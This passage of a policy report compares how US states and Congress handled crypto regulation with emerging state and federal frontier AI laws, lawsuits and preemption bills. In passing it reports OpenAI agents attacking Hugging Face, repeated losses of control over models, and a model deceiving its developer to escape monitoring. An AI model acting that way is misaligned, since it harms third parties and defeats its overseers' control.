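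California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and no court has decided the case yet. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

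This closely resembles the Tether case. In both, a state without a useful license or report used a general investigative power, met resistance, and made public a number that every other state could read. But Tether's owners resisted for almost two years, and AI models change far more in that time than a stablecoin does.

The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a misleading safety promise to a million Californians as a million violations by each, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants a binding order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, which would do more to prevent another attack than a fine at the low end of that range.

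Federal agencies were active here too. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) notes that reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers appeared a day before Bonta announced his subpoena. The attack was discovered by Hugging Face, not by a state or federal agency.

### Eight states and existing consumer law

A month before California sued, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits rely on consumer protection statutes, and none of the eight states has a frontier safety law like California's. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, misled them about its safety and failed to disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)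 lists claims that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections, including parental controls, and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. All the suing states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so the suits are not a partisan project of states that favor strict technology laws. The same article notes that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. SB 53's maximum penalty is much smaller, at $1 million per violation.

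Like the orders against BlockFi, these suits need no new statute or agreement among states, but they usually start after people have complained of harm. That delay may be tolerable when a chatbot gives bad advice, since a court can order changes before most users are affected, but it makes the suits a poor safeguard against a single catastrophic attack.

Besides changes to ChatGPT, some of the states want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order from one judge in Iowa or Montana would affect the model everyone uses, which is the problem Frazier raised about state rules on training. Eight courts could also define "aligned" in eight ways, leaving OpenAI without the kind of common text it can follow under the three frontier laws.

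## How did Washington override or absorb state crypto rules?

A company regulated by one national agency can avoid 49 different licenses or eight different court orders. Federal officials proposed giving financial technology companies that choice in 2016, more than eight years before Congress passed a law on any part of crypto.

### The fintech charter

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. Under the National Bank Act, a national bank generally does not need a state's permission to do business there. In December 2016 the OCC proposed to charter companies that lend or move money but take no deposits, and in July 2018 it began accepting applications. One such charter might have replaced most of the Texas exchange's money transmitter licenses.

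DFS and CSBS, the state regulators' association, sued the OCC. They argued that it can charter only companies in the "business of banking", and that a company without deposits is not in that business. A federal judge in Manhattan agreed with DFS in 2019. The appeals court threw out that decision in June 2021, in *Lacewell v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, but did not decide whether a bank must take deposits. DFS had claimed that it would lose the power to protect New Yorkers and the fees from companies that switched to federal supervision. The court held that neither loss was imminent, because no company without deposits had applied for the charter. A judge in Washington, DC, had dismissed two CSBS suits for similar reasons.

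The states never won a final judgment, but their suits still served their purpose, and the charter went unused. The risk of spending a year on an application and then losing the charter in court probably discouraged companies from applying, and the courts would not rule without an applicant.

### National trust charters

Crypto companies had more success with the national trust charter, which lets a company hold assets for customers under OCC supervision. Its legal basis is firmer, because Congress said in 1978 that the OCC may charter a national bank limited to trust business. The OCC conditionally approved its first crypto trust bank, Anchorage, in January 2021. The law firm Cahill counts five more conditional approvals in December 2025 and reports others in 2026. Much of the crypto business is nonfiduciary work, such as holding tokens without managing them in the client's interest, and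 the OCC affirmed that these banks may do it.

One of the five was Paxos, the New York trust company that DFS had ordered to stop issuing the BUSD stablecoin. Once Paxos converts to a national charter, the OCC will replace DFS as its supervisor, even if the company stays in New York.

The charter displaces less state law than its critics fear. The lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government note that the OCC believes it can override state money transmitter licensing in appropriate circumstances. But they say the override depends on the activity and does not extend to consumer financial laws in general. They also say it is unclear whether the override covers crypto statutes such as the BitLicense, because states could argue that running an exchange is not banking. A trust bank also takes on bank-style supervision and capital requirements, which may cost a small company more than the licenses it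 avoids.

CSBS still objects that the OCC is expanding trust charters beyond the limits in the National Bank Act, as Shrago writes for the association in *A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*. The courts left a similar question open in 2021. A new suit would face fewer obstacles because a state could now name companies that have applied for charters and the fees it stands to lose.

### One federal license for stablecoins

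Congress addressed part of the problem in the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025. The act covers stablecoins issued for payment or settlement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026). Only approved issuers may issue them in the United States. Starting in July 2028, exchanges may not sell Americans stablecoins from unapproved issuers, except for some foreign stablecoins.

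The federal *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires stablecoin issuers to hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of stablecoins. The reserves must be cash, bank deposits, government debt maturing within 93 days, or a few similar assets. Issuers must publish their reserve holdings monthly, may not lend the reserves out except in narrow cases, and may not pay holders interest.

A company that is not a bank can apply to the OCC. The act then overrides "any State requirement for a charter, license, or other authorization to do business" for that issuer, as it does for approved subsidiaries of insured banks. If the Texas exchange set up a company to issue its own stablecoin, that company could operate nationwide with one license.

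Congress also limited how long the OCC can take to review an application. The OCC has 30 days to tell an applicant whether the application is substantially complete and, if not, what is missing. If it doesn't decide within 120 days of receiving a substantially complete application, the act treats the application as approved. DFS, by contrast, can extend its deadline for a BitLicense. The OCC may refuse an application only if it finds the issuer's activities would be unsafe or unsound.

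States keep their consumer protection laws but will find it harder to investigate. Davis Polk reports that the OCC claims exclusive "visitorial" authority, the power to inspect a company and its records, over the nonbank stablecoin issuers it approves. The Supreme Court considered the same power over national banks in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). It ruled that a state attorney general could sue a national bank under valid state law but could not use the office's own subpoena to demand the bank's records before suing. If courts treat OCC-approved issuers the same way, states could not use such subpoenas against them, as New York did against Tether, and would lose the investigative tool that served them best in crypto.

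### The state track

An issuer with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding can choose state supervision instead, if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The state certifies that they are, and a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then has 30 days to review the certification. All three must approve it. A state that fails gets at least 180 days to fix its rules and, if it fails again, can appeal to a federal court.

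An issuer that grows past $10 billion has 360 days to move to the federal rules, under joint state and federal supervision. Otherwise it must stop issuing new coins until it falls back under the limit. BUSD had about $16 billion outstanding when DFS halted it, so under the act DFS would have had to share supervision of the coin or seek a waiver.

The waiver clause seems written with New York in mind, since the state has had published stablecoin rules since 2022. The clause favors states that were already supervising digital assets under their own rules about three months before the act passed, had approved at least one stablecoin issuer, and later win certification. Federal regulators must let such a state remain the only supervisor of an issuer above $10 billion unless they find clear and convincing evidence against it, a presumption that states starting now don't get.

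The GENIUS Act also gives one state's approval more weight in other states. Other states did not have to honor Wyoming's bank charter, but the Act limits what they can demand of an issuer that another state has approved under certified rules. Alston & Bird's *Implementation of the GENIUS Act’s ‘Substantially Similar’ Regulatory Framework* (2026) therefore predicts that issuers may be able to operate nationwide on one state's approval, and that states may compete for them. A small issuer has more reason to look for a lenient state than it did under the patchwork, though the certification test limits how lenient a state can be.

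CSBS wants Congress to repeal section 16(d), which Shrago describes as letting depository institutions without federal insurance move money and hold customers' assets in other states through a stablecoin subsidiary. A coalition of state officials, consumer groups and bank trade associations told Congress that the provision "creates opportunities for regulatory arbitrage". Wyoming does not require its crypto banks to have deposit insurance, so they could be among the main beneficiaries.

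### How similar is "substantially similar"?

The Department of the Treasury's *GENIUS Act Broad-Based Principles* (2026), published in April, proposed how to judge a state's rules. Under the proposal, according to King & Spalding's *New York Charts Its Course* (2026), a state must match the federal rules on reserve assets, money laundering controls and basic disclosures. It may set its own standards on capital and some kinds of risk management if they protect customers at least as well as the federal rules do.

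The proposal gives states "wide latitude" to depart from certain federal rules, according to Orrick's *Treasury issues first proposed rule under GENIUS Act on state stablecoin oversight* (2026). Shrago disagrees. CSBS reads the proposal as making the OCC's choices a minimum even where the OCC demanded more than Congress had, so every state would have to copy any mistake the OCC made. Buzbee made the same argument against federal ceilings. It is fairly persuasive on matters such as operational reserves, where nobody yet knows the right amount, but weaker on what counts as a safe reserve asset, because holders benefit when a dollar token means the same thing everywhere.

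The two sides also differ over capital. Shrago writes that the OCC expected most issuers under its proposed rule to hold between $6 million and $25 million, while state money transmitter laws can require more than $300 million from the largest. Under the formula in the states' model act, an issuer with $60 billion in assets would need $3 million plus $18 million plus $295 million, or $316 million, which is nearly 13 times the top of the OCC's range.

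An issuer that holds only cash and short-term government debt needs less capital than a bank that makes loans, so the lower figure may be reasonable in ordinary times. Neither figure would have covered the amount at risk in the worst scare so far. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the reserves for Circle's USDC stablecoin, and the coin traded below 90 cents until federal officials guaranteed the deposits.

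Federal regulators missed the GENIUS Act's July 18, 2026 deadline for final rules. The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* reports that the main packages were still proposals that day. The OCC issued its final rule on October 21, leaving issuers less than three months to prepare. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the rule and the act both take effect on January 18, 2027, and money laundering and sanctions are left to a separate rule.

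The federal law has also led states to pass more laws of their own. Shrago reports that in 2026 Georgia, Florida and Delaware wrote requirements like those in the GENIUS Act into their statutes, while Alabama and Maryland created licenses and told regulators to write the detailed rules. On one reading of the act, states must certify their rules by January 18, 2028, which would make 2027 the last chance for many legislatures to pass legislation in time. Several Senate offices that helped draft the act have asked the Treasury to confirm that states can certify later.

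### New York's rules become federal rules

DFS published the first state guidance on dollar stablecoins in June 2022. It required issuers to hold full reserves, redeem coins within two business days and have an independent accountant check the reserves. It also let issuers hold Treasury bills maturing within three months, close to the 93-day limit in the federal GENIUS Act. King & Spalding's lawyers write that Congress modeled several parts of the act on New York's framework. DFS's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, agrees. She has an interest in crediting her agency, but the similar terms support the claim.

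This is the best example in crypto of what Brandeis hoped states would do. New York wrote rules and supervised large issuers under them for three years, and Congress then adopted much of the design for the whole country. New York had also shown that an issuer could comply with such rules and stay in business. Congress left out some requirements, including the two-day redemption deadline, which it replaced with a requirement that issuers publish a policy for "timely" redemption. The OCC then put the same two-day deadline into its proposed rule.

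Federal rules now shape New York's. The state must align its rules with the federal ones to win certification, and DFS proposed a regulation to do this in June 2026. Shrago finds that the proposal largely mirrors the OCC's requirements, and it cites the OCC's proposed rule for its reserve, capital and liquidity standards. DFS will withdraw the 2022 guidance when the regulation takes effect. According to Orrick's *NYDFS files formal proposal to align stablecoin oversight with GENIUS Act* (2026), issuers that DFS has already approved can continue without a new application but must comply with the new terms within a year.

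New York kept some decisions for itself. Under the proposal, an issuer would need DFS's approval for its redemption policy and for each separately branded stablecoin. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, also points to a ban on issuers holding their own reserves. On most other questions, New York has given up writing the rules in return for the right to keep supervising issuers under them.

### Does the BitLicense still apply?

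A company with OCC approval to issue a stablecoin should not need a BitLicense to issue it in New York, because the act overrides "any" state license for such an issuer. Bloomberg Government's lawyers, however, wrote in January 2026 that it was unclear whether the override reached statutes written specifically for crypto. Their doubt is more convincing for an issuer's other activities than for issuing itself, since the BitLicense covers issuing a virtual currency and Congress could hardly have meant to leave that requirement in place.

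The act does not replace the BitLicense for exchanges. The Texas exchange still needs one to sell bitcoin, or someone else's stablecoin, to a customer in Buffalo. A stablecoin subsidiary would not help, because the act generally limits issuers to issuing and redeeming coins, managing reserves and closely related services. After the 2024 election, Castelluccio, Herring and Irwin (2024) had warned in *Federal Embrace Of Crypto Regs Won't Lower State Hurdles* that federal supervision generally does not exempt a company from the BitLicense. DFS has granted several BitLicenses since the act passed, so companies evidently still think they need them.

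### The CLARITY Act

Congress tried to settle the rules for exchanges in a second bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act). It would have split oversight between the SEC and the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), giving most of the authority to the CFTC, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics saw this as a way for the industry to escape serious scrutiny, but industry executives denied it.

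The bill would also have limited the states. The version the House passed in July 2025 treated many tokens as "covered securities", which states cannot require anyone to register, though they can still prosecute fraud. State securities bureaus had used registration rules to act first against BlockFi and Celsius. The bill might not have prevented those cases, because they concerned interest-paying accounts rather than the tokens themselves. But it would have narrowed the states' power to require registration, one of their most useful powers. Shrago adds that without the bill, states remain the only regulators of how exchanges sell stablecoins to consumers.

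The Senate Banking Committee approved its version of the Clarity Act on May 14, 2026, but the bill then stalled. Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed* attributes the delay mainly to objections over rewards for holding crypto and over ethics rules, along with the work of adding another committee's provisions. Senators left for their August recess without a final vote, though Majority Leader John Thune had scheduled a procedural vote (Ostroff and Sommerfield, *Senate Adjourns Without Clarity Act Vote*, 2026).

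That vote, on September 15, failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed to begin debate. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that a handful of Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it. The three disputes that Stablecoin Insider (2026) listed as still open before the vote were about stablecoin rewards, government ethics and illicit finance, not how much power to leave to the states.

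The bill was still pending in early November, when Senator Cynthia Lummis argued for it again, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). It will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

A bill can still pass after losing a vote. The Senate's stablecoin bill failed its first procedural vote by 48 to 49 in May 2025, as American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out* reports, partly because Democrats were concerned about the Trump family's crypto businesses. Senators changed the text, advanced the bill less than two weeks later and passed it in June. Supporters of CLARITY have already taken much longer than that to recover from their defeat.

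### What Congress left to the states

The table follows the Texas exchange through the activities it might want to combine, once the GENIUS Act takes effect.

| Activity | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Issue a stablecoin with federal approval | The OCC; states cannot require a license to issue it |
| Issue up to $10 billion of stablecoins with state approval | The home state, under certified rules |
| Sell other companies' stablecoins | States, through their licensing laws; from July 2028, federal law limits which coins |
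| Exchange bitcoin for dollars | States, apart from federal rules on money laundering |
| Hold customers' bitcoin | States, or the OCC if the company becomes a national trust bank |
| Treat customers fairly | States, through consumer protection law, alongside federal agencies |

Congress decided what must back a stablecoin and who may issue one, but left states in charge of most businesses that sell and store crypto, including the kind that lost customers' money in 2022. If the Texas exchange never issues a stablecoin, it needs the same state licenses as before the act. The SEC and CFTC can still write their own rules, but PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) warns that a later administration could change them.

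### Did the patchwork force Congress to act?

New York's BitLicense took effect in June 2015, but Congress did not create a national license until the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025. That law covers stablecoin issuers, and the bill for exchanges failed. If the cost of many state licenses had forced Congress to act, it should have acted first for exchanges and custodians, which bear most of that cost.

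The timing does not fit well either, because Congress acted after the states had started to reduce the burden. The best-known departures from New York happened in 2015, and states began sharing license reviews in 2018. By the time Congress acted, the industry was complaining most loudly about federal agencies. The SEC pursued crypto companies aggressively under President Biden and much less under Trump, and NPR describes the CLARITY Act as a way to stop the rules from changing with each president.

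State regulation may even have delayed a federal law by giving Congress another issue to argue about. In 2023 a House committee approved a stablecoin bill over the objections of its senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, who opposed letting states approve issuers without the Federal Reserve's consent. The $10 billion threshold was a later compromise on that question.

Other causes explain the timing better, though each leaves something out.

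The value of outstanding stablecoins rose from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to about $250 billion by mid-2025. This growth gave Washington a financial interest in stablecoins, because issuers invest much of their reserves in government debt. Shrago's account of why Congress acted lists banks' growing interest, the difficulty of keeping unregulated coins out, and the danger of a run, in which holders all try to redeem at once. It doesn't list the patchwork of state rules, but CSBS has little reason to blame that patchwork, so the omission doesn't show that the patchwork was unimportant.

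The 2022 failures of TerraUSD, Celsius and FTX made the case for regulation obvious. They cannot explain the timing alone, because Congress passed no legislation until 32 months after FTX collapsed. They also poorly explain why Congress chose stablecoins, since Celsius was a lender and FTX an exchange. TerraUSD was a stablecoin, but it relied on a sister token instead of cash reserves.

Crypto companies funded a group of political committees, led by Fairshake, that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of it went toward defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Other politicians almost certainly saw the risk of opposing the industry. The industry had nearly $200 million ready for the 2026 elections, according to Fortune (2026), but it still lost the CLARITY vote seven weeks before election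 day.

**The 2024 election** gave Republicans the presidency and the Senate, and Trump asked Congress for both bills. The GENIUS Act became law within six months of his inauguration, so the election is closer in time to the law than any of the other causes. The election was not enough by itself, because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans had 53 seats. Eighteen Democrats voted for the final version.

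The effects of money and the election are hard to separate because the industry helped decide who won. Both were present for the two bills, so they help explain how far each got but not why only one became law. The stablecoin bill had the advantage of covering a narrower business that banks and payment companies wanted to enter, and New York had already tested much of its design. The CLARITY Act ran to more than 600 pages and reopened a fight between banks and crypto companies over stablecoin rewards.

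Most likely, the election gave Congress the chance to pass a federal crypto law, and stablecoin growth determined which law came first. The patchwork of state rules had more influence on the law's contents than on its timing. Companies that had paid for dozens of state licenses wanted a single federal license to replace them, and they got one for stablecoins. States that had built their own regimes wanted to keep them, and New York and its allies won the state track and the waiver. With only one federal crypto law to study, nobody can say whether Congress would have waited longer without state rules, or by how much.

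## Is Washington following the same path on AI?

Congress overrode state licenses for stablecoin issuers and created a federal license in the same law, but the first federal attempts to remove state AI laws included no replacement. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that targeted those rules through lawsuits, grant conditions and agency action.

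### What an executive order can do

An executive order cannot override state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. A president can use an order to direct federal agencies, but states may still enforce their own laws and labs must still obey them. An agency can displace state law by regulation only where Congress has given it power over the subject, so the December order had to work indirectly.

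The executive order told the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states whose AI laws burdened interstate commerce, conflicted with federal rules or were otherwise unlawful. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some of the federal broadband money not needed for building networks, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

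The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. This was the part aimed most directly at laws like SB 53. But Congress gave the commission authority over communications services, and a court might well doubt that this authority covers a lab's safety framework. The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires a model to change truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices, but none of the three frontier laws requires this.

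The threats did not deter the states that cared most about frontier AI. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and the Illinois House passed a frontier AI bill in 2026 with no votes against.

Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, but federal pressure was only part of the reason. The order had singled out the state's 2024 law on consequential decisions, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law denied people equal protection because it made an exception for discrimination meant to increase diversity. The legislature acted before a court had decided whether the old law was constitutional, and lawmakers had been trying to rewrite it since 2024. The equal protection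 argument would also be of little use against a requirement to publish a safety plan.

### Do frontier laws burden interstate trade too much?

The task force would more likely rely on the dormant Commerce Clause to challenge the frontier laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses, but they strike down a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

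The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The justices unanimously refused to adopt a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere. They split on whether the burden was excessive. Five rejected the producers' claim, for different reasons, while six preserved the balancing test for future cases.

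The argument against state AI laws starts from that surviving test. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, warned Congress that state AI mandates may be unconstitutional if their burdens on interstate commerce substantially outweigh their local benefits. Frazier's contrast with pork supports this argument, because it suggests that a state rule on training would burden the rest of the country more than the pork rule did. California's law is also open to a further challenge because, unlike New York's, it has no clause limiting it to models made or offered in the state. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork law from an older one that had directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state.

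The reply is that the frontier laws treat a San Francisco lab and a Seattle lab alike, and mainly require documents from both. In the earlier example, complying with all three laws costs a lab about 1% of its revenue. A judge would struggle to call that burden clearly excessive compared with a risk of 50 deaths, though a skeptical judge might call the benefit speculative. California's law lacks the clause, but every major lab has customers in the state, so a court could enforce the law against those labs without deciding the case of a lab with no connection to California.

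The disclosure duties would therefore probably survive. A state rule on how to train a model would be much less likely to survive, because complying with it would change the product sold in the other 49 states. Illinois's annual audit requirement should be safe for now, since the auditor checks a lab's conduct without altering its model.

Thierer urged Congress not to wait for the courts. That advice suits both sides, because Congress can also authorize state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. A federal minimum standard that clearly authorized stricter state laws would end challenges to them under that clause.

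### The moratorium of 2025

The House had put the ten-year ban on state AI rules into the tax and spending bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate was using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but its Byrd rule excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the ban to broadband grants, so a state that wanted the money would have to pause its AI rules (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, compared the two texts and found that the committee had also dropped the House's exception for criminal laws.

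The House clause would have caused a lot of litigation. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) points out that the clause left unclear whether the ban covered systems in which a human makes the final decision, or software that only recommends one. The article adds that courts hesitate when Congress displaces state authority without replacing it.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the preemption provision. No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time, so the push for preemption began before any lab had paid to comply with one. The industry was reacting to bills and to laws on specific uses of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three frontier bills then pending, in California, New York and Michigan, all of which had moved away from liability and toward transparency. The California and New York bills became law by the end of the year.

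Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had led the effort to strike the moratorium. In March 2026 she released her own draft, which would override some state laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* calls it part of a Senate Republican push for preemption. But the draft would also require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to a summary from her office. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk.

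### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a fuller bargain in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the draft's main duties, which closely resemble the states' published frameworks and apply at the same $500 million revenue threshold. The draft proposed penalties of up to $1 million a day.

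The draft went beyond the state laws by requiring each large developer to hire a private "independent verification organization", licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. An Illinois auditor checks whether a lab followed its own plan, but this reviewer could find fault with the plan itself. The center's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office.

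That document also sorts state laws into three groups. It would "federalize" the three frontier laws, preempt others such as California's rule that developers summarize their training data, and preserve laws on the use of AI. Roll Call notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, legislators in California and New York would lose the power to strengthen the laws they had passed.

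Trahan's office presented the draft as cooperative federalism, like the Clean Air Act, because state attorneys general could help enforce it. The comparison is generous because, as the Center for American Progress points out, the Clean Air Act lets states adopt stronger protections, which the draft would have forbidden for three years.

The federal draft was stronger than the state laws it would have replaced in some ways and weaker in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that, under the draft, a critical safety incident did not have to cause actual harm, so a developer might have had to report stolen model weights before anyone got hurt. But the draft's definition left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which all three states' laws include.

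Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier safety, but judged it worse than no bill because it displaced too many state laws.

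### The FRONTIER Act's narrower trade

Obernolte and Trahan came back in late July with the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill, H.R. 9925, aims to avoid a patchwork of state laws. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers, but only in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Congresswoman Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

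The bill would replace the state laws with rules taken in large part from those laws. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Congresswoman Trahan's office, would bar a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. Its list of what the statement must contain follows New York's, down to the third contact person. The federal fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. New York's stablecoin rules reached federal law in a similar way, but regulators had already supervised companies under them for three years, while the RAISE Act, New York's AI law, had not yet taken effect.

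The bill also changed who counts as a large developer. A company would qualify with only $50 million in revenue if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A lab that had spent billions on development but earned only $100 million a year would be exempt from the main duties in all three states but subject to them under the federal bill.

Its definition of a reportable incident would probably have required OpenAI, that same month, to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face once the company learned of it. The summary lists loss of control over a model as a reportable incident without requiring an injury. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

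The act would also have let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a lab might lose six weeks of sales before a court heard any other challenge. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison. No state law gives officials comparable powers.

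As the bill defines it, the ban covers any state rule on catastrophic risk that requires a developer to obtain registration or approval before releasing a model. That wording appears to rule out an AI version of the BitLicense. But the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, including the consumer protection and unfair competition statutes that California and eight other states have used to sue OpenAI. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put any state suit on hold.

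The July bill would have done nearly the reverse of the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law. That act gives states a way to keep supervising issuers but may end their power to subpoena federally approved ones. The bill would have taken away states' AI-specific statutes but left them the general powers with which they had so far exposed the most.

The bill won over some critics. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praised it, and the Alliance for a Better Future called it "a serious step forward", in statements collected by Capitol Releases. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, stressed that it generally leaves states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Others still wanted more, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

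### From override to floor

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

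In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not have needed a license. Both provisions were weaker than those in the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

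By early December the leading proposals no longer preempted stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. She published a summary on November 19, according to the Targeted News Service. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined this one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

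Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing regime, since developers would need approval to release an advanced model. Washington already does something close to this informally. In June, Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. OpenAI then delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials agreed to it in July. The Center for American Progress argues that government approval has in practice become a condition of release. A letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) told the administration that such a review needs a statute, so that companies can see the rules in advance. The July FRONTIER Act would have gone further by barring even the president from using any other route to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

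The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors of the three bills. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal but object that most of it would take 18 months to start.

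| Proposal | Federal duties | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ten-year pause on most state AI rules | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Risk protocols, transparency reports, reports to Homeland Security | Overrides state rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | Draft |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Published frameworks, audits, licensed private verifiers | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act followed |
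| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same kinds of duty in tiers by size, plus emergency orders | Bars state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; government can block models | Overrides state AI laws | In negotiation when reported |
| Anthropic's proposal, October 2026 | Outside evaluation without licensed evaluators; blocking only through a court | Overrides some state laws | Anthropic promised to rewrite the state clause |
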